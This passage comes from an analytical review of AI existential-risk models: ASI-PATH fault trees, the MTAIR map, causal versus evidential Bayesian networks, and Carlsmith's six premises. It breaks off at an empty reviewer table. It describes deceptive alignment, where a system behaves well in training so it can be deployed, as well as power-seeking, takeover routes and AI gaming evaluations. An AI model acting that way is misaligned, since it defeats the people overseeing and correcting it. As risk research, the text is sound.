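Because AND gates join ASI-PATH's six conditions, blocking any one of them prevents the modelled catastrophe. The probability that all six hold also can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, however they depend on each other. A sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will build a seed AI must therefore put the risk by this route at 1% or less, whatever they think of the other five conditions. Engineers can also analyse a fault tree before they have any numbers. Jackson and colleagues describe how to search for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event.

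This only works if the conditions are necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying a standard list of factors for every kind of AI catastrophe, because a zero for any factor makes the risk zero. An AI's ability to keep operating, for instance, isn't always necessary, because a single action can do damage that lasts after the system has stopped.

Fault trees also handle partial failures badly. Containment might hold for two years and then break, which would give people two more years to work on the AI's goals. An AI's goals might be safe in most situations but not all. In ASI-PATH, containment either fails or doesn't, and goals are either safe or unsafe. Putting a probability on each node doesn't fix this, because a 50% chance that containment fails completely is different from containment that partly works.

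Another difficulty is that a single cause can affect several conditions. Barrett and Baum noted that an early seed AI might run on weaker hardware and improve more slowly, making it easier to contain, but people would also have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. The date a seed AI is built therefore affects two of the six conditions in opposite directions, but the tree has no node for it.

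Similarly, isolating an AI from the outside world makes escape harder, but Baum and colleagues pointed out that it could also limit the AI's chances to learn human values. If isolation lowered the probability of containment failure from their average of 0.51 to 0.41, the overall risk would fall unless the probability of unsafe goals rose from 0.55 to about 0.68 or more. They did not estimate the size of either effect.

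The hardest problem is completeness. The calculated risk will be too low if the modeller omits a route to catastrophe, and too high if they omit a safeguard that could stop one of the listed routes. ASI-PATH's "other" nodes allow for unknown kinds of seed AI and unknown safety measures, but any probability assigned to them would be a guess. The tree has no "other" node directly under the top event, so it cannot represent a catastrophe without a seed AI. Sienicki and Sienicki include one such route, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, which can happen even if the system has little autonomy.

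*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024), a later paper by ASI-PATH's co-author, covers a wider range of routes. In one gradual takeover, companies automate more and more of the economy with language models, until people can't remove the systems without severe disruption. Eventually people lose oversight of them and can no longer get the resources they need to survive. This can happen without any single system making itself superintelligent. Baum lists seven characteristics that might matter for a takeover, including hacking, strategic planning and dangerous goals, but warns that they "may be neither necessary nor sufficient". This probably reflects current knowledge better than six necessary conditions do, but it gives up the simple upper bound that the AND gates provide.

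The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues makes the search for routes more systematic. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its possible actions, and the parts of society it could affect. They look for hazards from both competence and incompetence, and trace routes backwards from possible harms. Working through categories should turn up hazards that nobody has written a scenario about, but it can't show how many have been missed.

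## The MTAIR map of hypotheses about AI risk

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) starts from disagreements among researchers, whereas a fault tree starts from a catastrophe. Its diagram phrases 15 disputed hypotheses as questions, with arrows from the possible answers to the problems and research approaches each answer favours.

One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent with its own goals. The main alternative is a large collection of specialised AI services, none of which pursues long-term goals across many fields. Another is whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. Someone who answers yes to both questions has reason to want something close to a proof that a system is safe before anyone runs it. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually and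 early systems to accept correction has more reason to rely on trial and error.

The diagram has no probabilities. Readers answer yes, no or "defer" and follow the arrows, which Cottier and Shah described as soft relations rather than logical implications. Cottier and Shah left out important premises that few people in the field disputed, such as the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

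One reader objected in the comments that the diagram covered only accidents, not deliberate misuse. The reader added that even for accidents, it left out how the people involved would behave, such as whether developers would fix the cause of a safety problem or patch the symptom and redeploy the system. One of the two authors agreed that this was a real crux and that the work should expand to include it.

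### Two phases, one of them finished

Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the MTAIR project, which aimed to build the larger version. It began with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" Cottier and other researchers from outside the laboratory volunteered. After that year, the outside members continued with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute paid Eth, and Englander had a grant from another Johns Hopkins institute.

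The team planned two phases. They would first map the hypotheses and how they affect each other, based on the literature and comments from other researchers. They would then collect probabilities from experts and run the map as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which software repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and records how often each outcome occurs. Users could replace any expert's probability with their own.

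The MTAIR team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. A box in an Analytica diagram can be a single variable or a module that opens to show another diagram. The arrows in the map do not necessarily represent causes. Anyone with Windows could view the model in the free version, but editing the whole model required an expensive licence.

Davidmanheim published the map in eight posts starting in July 2021 and asked readers to point out errors and missing cruxes. By then the first phase was well advanced and the second was mostly a plan.

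### How hard it is to improve a mind

The map starts with a module on analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. Its main question is how hard it would be to make a machine slightly more intelligent once it had reached high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Since nobody had built such a machine, the team used evidence from human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the human brain. If the ancestors of modern humans became intelligent quickly, without much stronger selection for intelligence than earlier primates faced, then the problems along the way probably did not get harder and harder. The economist Robin Hanson used machine learning to argue the opposite. He said that if the field advanced in leaps, a few breakthrough papers would attract an unusually large share of the citations, and that they do not.

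The team used a naive Bayes classifier to combine such facts. For each fact, the classifier compares how likely the fact would be if improvements were easy with how likely it would be if they were hard. This lets someone be confident about a fact of evolution while doubting that it is very relevant to computers.

The method is "naive" because it treats the facts as independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that improvements are easy, and that each of the five areas supplies a fact 1.5 times as likely if they are easy as if they are hard. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the probability to 88%. If the five facts were the same evidence in different forms, the probability should rise only to 60%. Some of the areas do overlap, since the human brain is a product of human evolution.

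The same module covers whether improvements get rapidly harder beyond HLMI, whether there is a ceiling not far above human ability, and whether progress depends mainly on intelligence or on external factors, such as slow experiments. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks external constraints would prevent an AI from improving itself explosively. The answers to these questions affect most of the later parts of the map.

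### When HLMI arrives, and in what form

The next part of the map models when someone will build HLMI and what kind it will be. It includes six approaches: evolutionary algorithms, current deep learning with ordinary advances, hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods, designs based on cognitive science, whole-brain emulation, and brain-like hardware or algorithms that do not copy a brain. A seventh category covers anything else. Each approach succeeds once its hardware and software are both ready, and HLMI arrives when the first approach succeeds.

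This arrangement of gates introduces two errors. If the estimated date for every approach is off by a random amount, the modeller has probably dated the earliest-looking approach too early. Within a single approach, the modeller has probably dated the latest-looking requirement too late. The team recognised that the first error makes the overall estimate earlier and the second makes it later, but did not know which was larger and left both in.

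For hardware, the model divides a project's likely budget by the price of computing power, then compares the result with several estimates of how much computation HLMI needs. Most of these estimates come from a draft report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. One is based on the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another on the vastly larger amount involved in the evolution of humans. Someone who expects deep learning to reach HLMI soon after computers match the brain can give most weight to the human-lifetime estimate. Someone who doubts this can accept the model's "hard paths hypothesis", that few training environments lead straightforwardly to general intelligence. Two people can therefore use the same model to see which node makes their dates differ.

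The team added a calculation from the outside view. They set the probability of HLMI arriving in a given year at

P = 1/(Y + m)

where Y is the number of years people have already tried and m depends on how long comparable efforts took. It is a relative of the 1/(n + 2) rule that Barrett and colleagues used for launches on a false alarm, and here too a long record of failure lowers the estimate. In an example the team itself called dubious, the comparable efforts were nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. Two successes in about 88 years of work give m = 44. Counting from 1956, the chance of HLMI in 2022 is 1/(66 + 44), or 0.9%.

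Applied to later years, that rule gives a 21% chance of HLMI by the end of 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2130. Using the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions as the comparison instead, the team's figures give a 0.3% chance for 2022 and about 8% by 2050. The team also planned a version that counts doublings of computing power instead of years, which would give earlier dates if hardware drives progress and keeps growing quickly.

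### Takeoff and who controls it

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), the fourth post in the series, covers the transition from HLMI to superintelligent AI, and divides it into four questions:

- Will AI improve AI in a loop, until progress becomes almost vertical?
- Will capabilities jump around the time of HLMI even without such a loop?
- How fast will the economy grow once HLMI is a mature technology?
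- Will many comparably powerful systems exist, or only one or a few?

The post gives the team's reading of what three well-known participants in the debate had said publicly, along with a generic sceptic.

| | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | Robin Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | yes | yes | no | no |
| Jump around HLMI | yes | no | no | no |
| Economic growth | Ever faster, with no significant slower doublings first | Ever faster, after doublings that take about a year | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years or more slowly |
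| Many comparable systems | no | yes | yes | yes |

A single scale from "slow" to "fast" would hide much of the difference between these views. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about the explosion and with Hanson about the jump. Hanson expects no explosion, but an economy that doubles every month would still be far outside human experience.

In the model, better software can cause an intelligence explosion only if improvements do not get exponentially harder, there is no low ceiling on intelligence, and progress does not have to wait for physical processes that nobody can speed up. An explosion could also come through hardware, if HLMI designs better chips that run more copies of HLMI, which then design better chips. The team acknowledged leaving out a third possibility, in which neither loop could sustain itself alone but the two together could.

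AI capability could jump suddenly without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. For example, 99% of the work of emulating a brain may produce a program that does almost nothing, and the last step could bring it to human ability. A jump makes it more likely that one project will lead, because one project will presumably make the jump first.

### Learned optimisation and safety research

*Modeling risks from learned optimization* deals with the problem of mesa-optimisation, which occurs when a trained model is itself an optimiser, searching for ways to achieve some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The usual comparison is with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who pursue pleasure and other things even when these lead to fewer children.

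This module covers whether training will produce such optimisers and whether they will make HLMI incorrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it. The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which the system does well in training so that its developers will deploy it and it can then pursue a different goal. Bostrom's treacherous turn, described above, has the same structure.

The safety research modules cover whether particular research programmes will succeed and how success would change the rest of the map. Some programmes aim to keep AI systems correctable, while others try to give a system the right values before it becomes powerful. The team found these modules hard to build because, for many of the programmes, they were still working out how the research was supposed to help. They described the results as approximate.

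### From misaligned HLMI to a takeover

All these modules feed into the failure modes. The team ended the model at points of no return, meaning states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely. They did not model the catastrophes themselves in detail because there are too many ways one could happen.

For HLMI to be misaligned, the map requires all of the following:

- Someone builds HLMI.
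- Nobody finds a way to align it before it arrives, or before some earlier point of no return.
- People cannot correct its course as they go.

So people have two chances to avoid misalignment, and one success is enough, a point that Barrett and Baum had left open in ASI-PATH.

In the model, correcting course is fairly easy if HLMI is corrigible. If it isn't, people first have to notice the problem, which is harder when the system is deceptive or seeks influence, and then act in time, which is harder when its capabilities grow quickly. AI systems just short of HLMI could help by speeding up safety research more than capabilities, especially if researchers can automate work on the remaining safety problems.

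Misaligned HLMI does not yet mean a catastrophe. On this branch, the leading project must also gain a decisive strategic advantage. A "project" can be a company team, a state laboratory, an army or a rogue group, together with its AI systems. It can gain the advantage only if governments, laws and other institutions, which may include rival AI systems, fail to stop it. The map has three routes:

- The first HLMI overtakes the rest of the world before it has competitors.
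- One HLMI among several overtakes everyone else, including the others.
- Several HLMIs form a coalition that does so.

How large a lead is decisive? The team took an upper bound from the case in which a project simply outgrows everyone else, without seizing or sabotaging anything, until it produces more than half of the world's output. For a project that starts with a share s of world output and doubles in size every d months, while the rest of the world stands still, the time needed is

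t = d × log₂((1 − s)/s)

Starting from 0.1% takes about ten doublings. At one doubling a month, a project would need a lead of ten months over its rivals, but at one a year it would need ten years. (The starting share and growth rates here are invented.)

A project might need much less. The team noted that Hitler first took control of Germany mainly by manipulating its political system, not by owning most of its economy, and that Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his takeover of Europe, not before it. It is uncertain whether an AI could do anything similar, so the team allowed for a very wide range of leads.

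The project must also want the advantage. One possibility is that its HLMI seeks influence, perhaps because power is useful for almost any goal (the instrumental convergence thesis), although this argument depends on how closely the system resembles an agent pursuing a goal. The other possibility is that the HLMI obeys owners who tell it to take over.

Finally, the model produces a catastrophe if the project that takes over is misaligned, meaning that either the HLMI has the wrong goals or it serves people whose goals are bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The team called the second case existential misuse. Cottier and Shah's diagram left it out, and alignment research alone cannot prevent it, because the system may be doing what its owners intend.

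Takeoff speed affects more than one step in this path. A fast takeoff leaves less time to correct HLMI and also tends to widen the leader's advantage. Suppose that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, that the chance of misalignment is 60% in a fast takeoff and 20% in a slow one, and that the chance of a decisive advantage is 50% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. Multiplying the average chances, 40% and 30%, gives a risk of 12%. Calculating the risk separately for each case gives 30% and 2%, which average to 16%. MTAIR has a node for this kind of shared cause, which ASI-PATH lacked, and including it raises the estimated risk by a third with these invented numbers.

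### Losing control without a takeover

In the other failure modes, nobody gains a decisive advantage. AI systems acquire influence gradually and in many places, or people use them to compete until little of value remains. The team modelled three such outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Is misaligned HLMI necessary? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Human control fades while AI systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want | yes | The stand-ins differ enough from what people want to threaten humanity's future, and society probably depends on AI |
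| Correlated automation failure | A sudden change causes a failure of automated systems too large to reverse | yes | The systems seek influence, and society probably depends on AI |
| Extreme Moloch | Competition destroys most of what people value | no | Competition between many powerful groups is extreme enough |

The last outcome is named after an essay about destructive competition. It can happen even if every AI system does what its owner wants, because the conflict is between the owners. It can also happen if people don't depend on AI to survive. Dependence matters in the first two outcomes because a society that could still manage without AI might switch the systems off, or recover after a collapse.

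Because all three outcomes require that no project takes over, a policy that only prevents takeovers could make them more likely. If a treaty stopped any company from gaining a decisive advantage but did nothing to align the systems, some futures that would have ended in a takeover would end in a slow-rolling catastrophe instead. The total risk would then fall by less than the risk of takeover did.

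The team considered this part of the map weak, partly because researchers disagreed on how to tell the failure modes apart. The team named three faults.

The map's outcomes are too binary. A stand-in goal either is or isn't bad enough to threaten humanity's future, and a cause either produces its effect or doesn't. Fault trees have the same problem with containment that partly works, and opening more modules in the map does not fix it.

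The map also leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, so it cannot represent a society that loses control of its AI systems for ten years and then regains it. This omission makes the calculated risk too high, by an amount that depends on how often people could regain control.

The model also does not allow for a world in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. Including this possibility could change the result in either direction. Aligned systems might help people find and restrain the others, but a few misaligned systems might be enough to cause great damage.

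The team also had trouble modeling feedback, because a Bayesian network cannot contain loops. The timeline model therefore cannot represent early AI enlarging the economy, which would increase budgets for AI research and bring HLMI closer.

### Whether the full map ever had numbers

Parts of the map had numbers in 2021, including the timeline example and some rough categories. The team had also built a dashboard where users could enter their own probabilities and see the results change. But a team member told a reader that they had not yet got to formal elicitation or much of the quantitative work. A year later, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* described an "initial software-based implementation that can incorporate probability estimates". This phrase describes what the software could do and gives no results.

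The team's 2023 calculation of existential risk used Carlsmith's six premises instead of their own map. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) also used Carlsmith's argument, as a test case for software that extracts Bayesian networks from text. It therefore seems that no one has calculated a probability of catastrophe from the full MTAIR map.

Some nodes in the MTAIR map were not ready for expert elicitation, because experts would have had to help design those parts of the model before they could give probabilities. The module on whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would behave like an agent maximising some quantity was unfinished, even though the chance that HLMI seeks influence depends on it. The team also did not know how to estimate when researchers would have the software for several approaches to HLMI.

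### What the team learned from drawing it

Yudkowsky and Christiano had long argued about whether human evolution is an example of a sudden gain in intelligence, and each used his answer to support his view of takeoff. The team concluded that the link between the answer and the view was an unstated belief about how hard it is to improve a mind already near human level. They gave that belief its own node and found that many models of takeoff depended mainly on it. Readers can then see that evidence about evolution matters to the dispute only as far as it changes this belief.

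Other terms turned out to be unclear when the team tried to quantify them. For example, researchers often disagree about how many breakthroughs remain before HLMI. The team counted about three major paradigms in the history of AI and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. They defined "few" as up to two new paradigms and nine breakthroughs, and a "huge number" as more than ten paradigms and 100 breakthroughs. But they had not settled what counted as a fundamental breakthrough, so two experts could choose the same category and mean different things.

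The term "intelligence" caused a similar problem. In the model, intelligence, capability and economic usefulness are roughly one quantity. The team itself gave the counterexample of a future language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9%. The gain in test score is small and predictable, but if it also lets the system plan a year ahead instead of a day, the system might go from writing news articles to running companies. Whether this counts as a jump depends on which quantity the modeller means, and in 2021 nearly all the evidence about how AI improves with more computing power came from test scores.

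The team expected people to dispute the arrows as well as the numbers. Someone who rejects the link between agency and self-improvement can express that by changing a probability only if the model has a node for the link. Adding such nodes lets critics express their objections in the model, but it also enlarges a map whose size was already a problem. One commenter who admired the posts suggested that they had received too little attention because they were so long and dense, and proposed an interactive website where readers could open one part at a time.

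## Whether an arrow means cause or evidence

Two graphs about AI risk can have the same nodes but use arrows differently. The arrows may run from causes to effects, to model how a catastrophe would unfold, or from evidence to conclusions, to record someone's reasons for expecting one. Smoke is evidence of fire, so a graph of reasons can have an arrow from smoke to fire, even though the fire causes the smoke.

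Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH tree is mostly a causal model, in which each lower node is "at fault for causing" the node above it. The MTAIR map is closer to a network of beliefs, since only some of its arrows stand for causes. In the conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues accepted either causal or evidential links and did not ask their interviewees which kind they meant.

The arithmetic is the same whether an arrow means cause or evidence. Pearl describes Bayesian networks as models of the environment rather than of anyone's reasoning, but he also notes that the factorisation holds for arrows drawn in a non-causal order. The meaning of the arrows matters when someone wants to act, because predicting the result of an intervention requires causal knowledge, while probabilities are enough to work out what to expect after an observation.

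### Observing a warning and making one happen

In the invented network with a misaligned system (M), a warning (W) and a catastrophe (C), observing a warning raises the risk from 4% to about 5.6%. Suppose someone could instead ensure that a warning occurs, whether or not the system is misaligned. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, writes this action as do(W) and represents it by deleting the arrows into W, because W no longer depends on its usual causes. The rest of the network stays the same.

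Observing: P(C | W) = P(C | W, M) × P(M | W) = 0.1 × 0.556 ≈ 0.056

Setting: P(C | do(W)) = P(C | W, M) × P(M) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Both formulas leave out the case of an aligned system because it never causes a catastrophe here. They differ only in the probability of misalignment. A warning that was going to happen anyway is no evidence of misalignment, so that probability stays at 20%, and the warning changes the risk of catastrophe only through its protective effect.

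| | Risk if people observe it | Risk if someone ensures it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 5.6% | 2% |
| No warning | 3.7% | 6% |

With these numbers, suppressing warnings raises the risk from 4% to 6%. Someone who read the middle column as the effects of a policy would wrongly conclude that suppressing them makes the world safer.

No one can detect this mistake from the probabilities alone. The three arrows in the network can point in six ways without forming a loop, and with suitable tables all six graphs give the same probability to every combination of M, W and C. But the risk of catastrophe if someone ensures a warning depends on the graph. It is 2% in the original, 5.6% in the two where nothing points to W, and 4% in the three where C points to W, since in those a warning is a result of the catastrophe and cannot affect it. To choose between such graphs, Pearl recommends asking which variable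 responds to which. Answering that takes a judgment about how the world works, as well as about which things tend to occur together.

A record of past deployments might not settle the question either. If it listed only warnings and catastrophes, systems that had produced warnings would show a higher rate of catastrophe. An analyst could correct for this by comparing misaligned systems only with each other, but nobody can observe misalignment directly. Pearl's back-door criterion sometimes allows the analyst to adjust for a different variable instead, if it blocks every path that leads from the warning back through its causes and on to the catastrophe. No other variable can do this here because the only such path in this network runs through misalignment (M) itself.

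The 2% also depends on people responding to an arranged warning as they would to any other. The textbook section *Probabilistic Causal Models* includes this condition in its definition of a causal network, in which each variable's probability given its parents is the same whether someone observes the parents' values or sets them. If a regulator arranged a warning for every system, developers might learn to ignore warnings. If they ignored them completely, the risk would be 6%, higher than with no policy.

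People can distinguish between observing a variable and setting it if they know which one they are dealing with. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four learning experiments in which people made different predictions depending on whether they believed an event had simply occurred or someone had brought it about. So a forecaster may give one probability of extinction "if there is a warning by 2030" and another if a law guarantees that warning. If the wording of a question leaves this unclear, the average forecast can mix both kinds of answer.

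### Evolution, expert surveys and failed tests

Unlike a warning, which could affect a catastrophe, human evolution doesn't make computers easier to improve. The MTAIR map includes it as evidence, because the difficulty of improving a mind might explain both the speed of human evolution and the future speed of AI progress.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this analogy. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in capabilities. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when their generation dies. Humans escaped this bottleneck once they could pass substantial knowledge to their children. In another posting of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that this alone explains the human leap, so there is no reason to infer a general tendency towards leaps.

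A numerical example illustrates Pope's objection. Suppose the leap has two possible explanations: minds in general are easy to improve, or a bottleneck peculiar to evolution had just opened. Each has an independent probability of 50%, either is enough to produce the leap, and nothing else could. The leap then raises the probability that minds are easy to improve from 50% to 67%. Learning that the bottleneck did open returns it to 50%, an effect called explaining away. In the MTAIR classifier, someone who agreed with Pope could enter the same probability for the leap whether improvements are easy or hard, and evolution would then have no effect on the result. If the bottleneck might not have been enough on its own, though, evolution would still be some evidence that minds are easy to improve.

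ASI-PATH also has a node of this sort, for whether an AI can, in principle, reach superintelligence by improving itself. The answer is disputed, but it is already fixed, and no review board can change it. A probability of 50% on that node measures ignorance. An argument about evolution could reasonably change that probability, but the fault tree cannot represent the argument.

An expert survey is harder to place because it can be both evidence and a cause. If most AI researchers expect a catastrophe, that is evidence of danger, provided that their opinions respond to the danger. Replacing the pessimists on the panel with optimists would change the survey's result without changing the danger. But a published survey might also persuade a government to act, and the network would then need a second arrow, from the survey to the government's response.

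Acting on the evidence of a problem instead of the problem itself can go badly wrong, as a failed alignment test shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of systems are misaligned, and that a test catches 80% of them but also fails 10% of the aligned ones. A failure raises the probability of misalignment to 67%, and a pass lowers it to 5%. Now a developer whose system has failed trains it on that test until it passes. If the training fixed the underlying goals, the pass is good news. If it only taught the system the right answers, the probability of misalignment is still 67%, but anyone who sees only the final pass will put it at 5%. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the related concerns that developers might game evaluations and that AI systems might recognise when they are being evaluated.

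In the conditional-tree question "No aligned AGI", an AGI counts as aligned by 2070 only if it does well on the best alignment tests of the time and surveys show that experts believe it is aligned. These conditions are sensible evidence for a forecaster, but they would be poor policy targets because a company could meet them by getting better at passing tests and reassuring experts.

Another question, about power-seeking behaviour, combines a warning sign with the response to it. The answer is yes if, by 2050, an AI does something like acquiring significant resources or infiltrating key systems, and its developers then have to try to disable or destroy it at a cost of more than $5 million. More dangerous AI systems would make a yes more likely, but so would a law requiring developers to shut such systems down promptly, which would presumably reduce the risk. A forecaster's answer to "how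 much would a yes change your estimate?" combines both possibilities, so nobody could use it to judge the law.

McCaslin and colleagues held that events in a conditional tree matter to policy in proportion to how likely they are and how strongly they are related to the outcome. That is right for deciding what to monitor. But an event can predict the outcome without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts the weather, so policymakers should not necessarily try to bring about or prevent the most strongly related events. The Forecasting Research Institute's wider plan has a separate step for evaluating policies, in which experts and skilled forecasters predict which ones would reduce the risk most.

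### Counting one premise twice

People who argue that AI is dangerous often offer several arguments, and it is tempting to treat each one as a separate chance of being right. Suppose that two arguments both need the premise that advanced AI will pursue long-term goals, which has a probability of 50%. Each also needs a premise of its own, with a probability of 60%. Each argument therefore has a 30% chance of being sound. Treated as independent, the chance that at least one is sound is

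1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

This can't be right, because both arguments fail if the shared premise is false, and there is a 50% chance of that. The correct calculation takes the shared premise out first:

0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.42

With ten such arguments, the naive answer would be 97%, but the true answer could never exceed 50%, so a long list of arguments can be much weaker than it looks.

The remedy is a single node for the shared premise, just as it is for a training method shared by two developers. The MTAIR map can do this even when the arguments are in different modules, because Analytica lets a modeller place copies of a node, called aliases, that link back to the original. Aliases are mainly for making the diagrams readable, but they also ensure that the premise has the same probability wherever it appears. Someone still has to notice when two differently worded nodes express the same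 premise, because the software can't detect this.

Evidence can overlap in the same way. Jackson and colleagues list experiments, historical incidents and expert judgment as sources of data for risk models, and hope that modellers will eventually combine them. They also point out that experts struggle to give informed judgments without results from the other two. Suppose a modeller thinks a system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and an evaluation then produces a result that is four times as likely if the system is misaligned as if it isn't. The probability rises to 50%. The modeller then surveys experts, who are worried because they have read about the evaluation. Counting their worry as another factor of four raises the probability to 80%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

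Leaving the survey out would be too strict, because experts may know things that the evaluation missed. The modeller can draw an arrow from the evaluation to the experts' opinions, and then estimate how much more worried experts who have seen the result would be if the system were misaligned than if it were aligned. Only that difference counts as new evidence. It is hard to estimate, particularly when the experts can't say how much of their opinion came from one report.

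### Causes and reasons in one graph

A belief network suits a subject in which much of the evidence consists of arguments, because it can include an analogy, an objection to the analogy, and a doubt about whether a test measures what its designers intended. In a purely causal model, a reader persuaded by Pope would have to change a probability and could not record the reason in the model. A belief network also needs only one arrow between two claims that support each other, since learning that either is true changes the probability of the other.

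Causes that affect each other are harder to model. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*, give the example of poverty and sickness, which cause each other, so a modeller has to represent each at several points in time. The MTAIR team could in principle have handled the loop between early AI and research budgets this way, but the map would have needed a new set of nodes for each period.

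A causal model makes interventions simple to represent. Suppose better monitoring raises the probability that a misaligned system produces a warning from 0.5 to 0.9. In the causal version of the M-W-C network, where the arrow runs from M to W, this changes one number. If the arrow runs from W to M instead, the same policy changes three of the seven numbers, including the probability of misalignment after a warning, which rises from 56% to 69%. An expert would have to work out all three, even though better monitoring doesn't change the system's goals.

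A government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would change, even for the final steps before human extinction, and predicting the effects of interventions is one of the things a causal model does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains. A commenter on the forum post *Bayesian networks aren't necessarily causal* reasonably objected that causal models are useful mainly when the same network applies to many cases that differ by simple interventions, such as a garden where the sprinkler is off on some days and a tarpaulin covers the grass on others. Extinction would happen at most once, but many of the steps before it, such as training runs, tests and deployments, happen repeatedly, and developers do them in different ways.

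One graph can show both causes and evidence if the modeller treats evidence as an effect of what it is evidence for. Arrows then run from misalignment to the test result, and from the difficulty of improving minds to both the speed of human evolution and the speed of AI progress. Updating on evidence works against the direction of the arrows, as it did when a warning raised the probability of misalignment. The MTAIR classifier already calculates this way, although the arrows on the map run from the evidence to the conclusion.

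A graph drawn this way gives sensible answers when someone tampers with the evidence. Forcing a test result cuts the arrow from misalignment to the test, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't change unless the result has effects of its own, such as a decision to deploy. The modeller has to draw those effects too, and split any node that combines a danger with the response to it. Jackson and colleagues' claim that Bayesian networks make causal structure explicit is true only of arrows that someone drew as causes. Before using a map like MTAIR's to choose a policy, its builders would have to check that each arrow between the policy and the catastrophe would still hold if somebody changed the node at its start.

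## Carlsmith's six premises as a working model

The MTAIR team based its 2023 calculation on Carlsmith's six premises about what happens by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. APS systems are AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
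| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways when in use are much harder to build than ones that would, because of problems with their objectives, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs that lead them, because of those problems, to seek power in unintended and high-impact ways (say, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them) | 65% | 13.5% |
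| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. A Bayesian network of six yes-or-no nodes, with an arrow from each node to every later one, needs 63 probabilities. Carlsmith needed only six, one from each node's table, because he was calculating the chance that all six premises are true. His total therefore leaves out catastrophes in which a premise is false. For example, a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power, or someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking of this kind.

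### Carlsmith's reasons

The 65% for the first premise was Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He gave the second premise 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people want AI to do. The other 20% was mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do those tasks just as well.

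Carlsmith found the third premise harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and its developers have some control over those. The premise also requires dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy. A system could do this by deceiving its developers, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. Developers might also overestimate their ability to control a profitable system, or release a risky one because their competitors would.

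If the first three premises hold, people are probably building dangerous systems and are tempted to use them, so Carlsmith thought serious failures, the fourth premise, were more likely than not. He put the probability at 65% rather than higher because he expected smaller incidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of disempowering humanity. He had thought least about the sixth premise.

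Carlsmith did not put much trust in the overall estimate. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. As a check, he divided the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new probabilities for the individual premises. Even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%, so faster AI progress can't explain the change through that premise alone. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the argument doesn't cover.

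### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, commissioned reviews of the draft. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects the twelve reviews that the reviewers agreed to publish and summarizes their probabilities. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Aschenbrenner asked for rough numbers, on the grounds that even these are better than words like "plausible". The table gives each reviewer's answers in per cent, their product, and the overall risk the reviewer reported.

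| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Reviewer's overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
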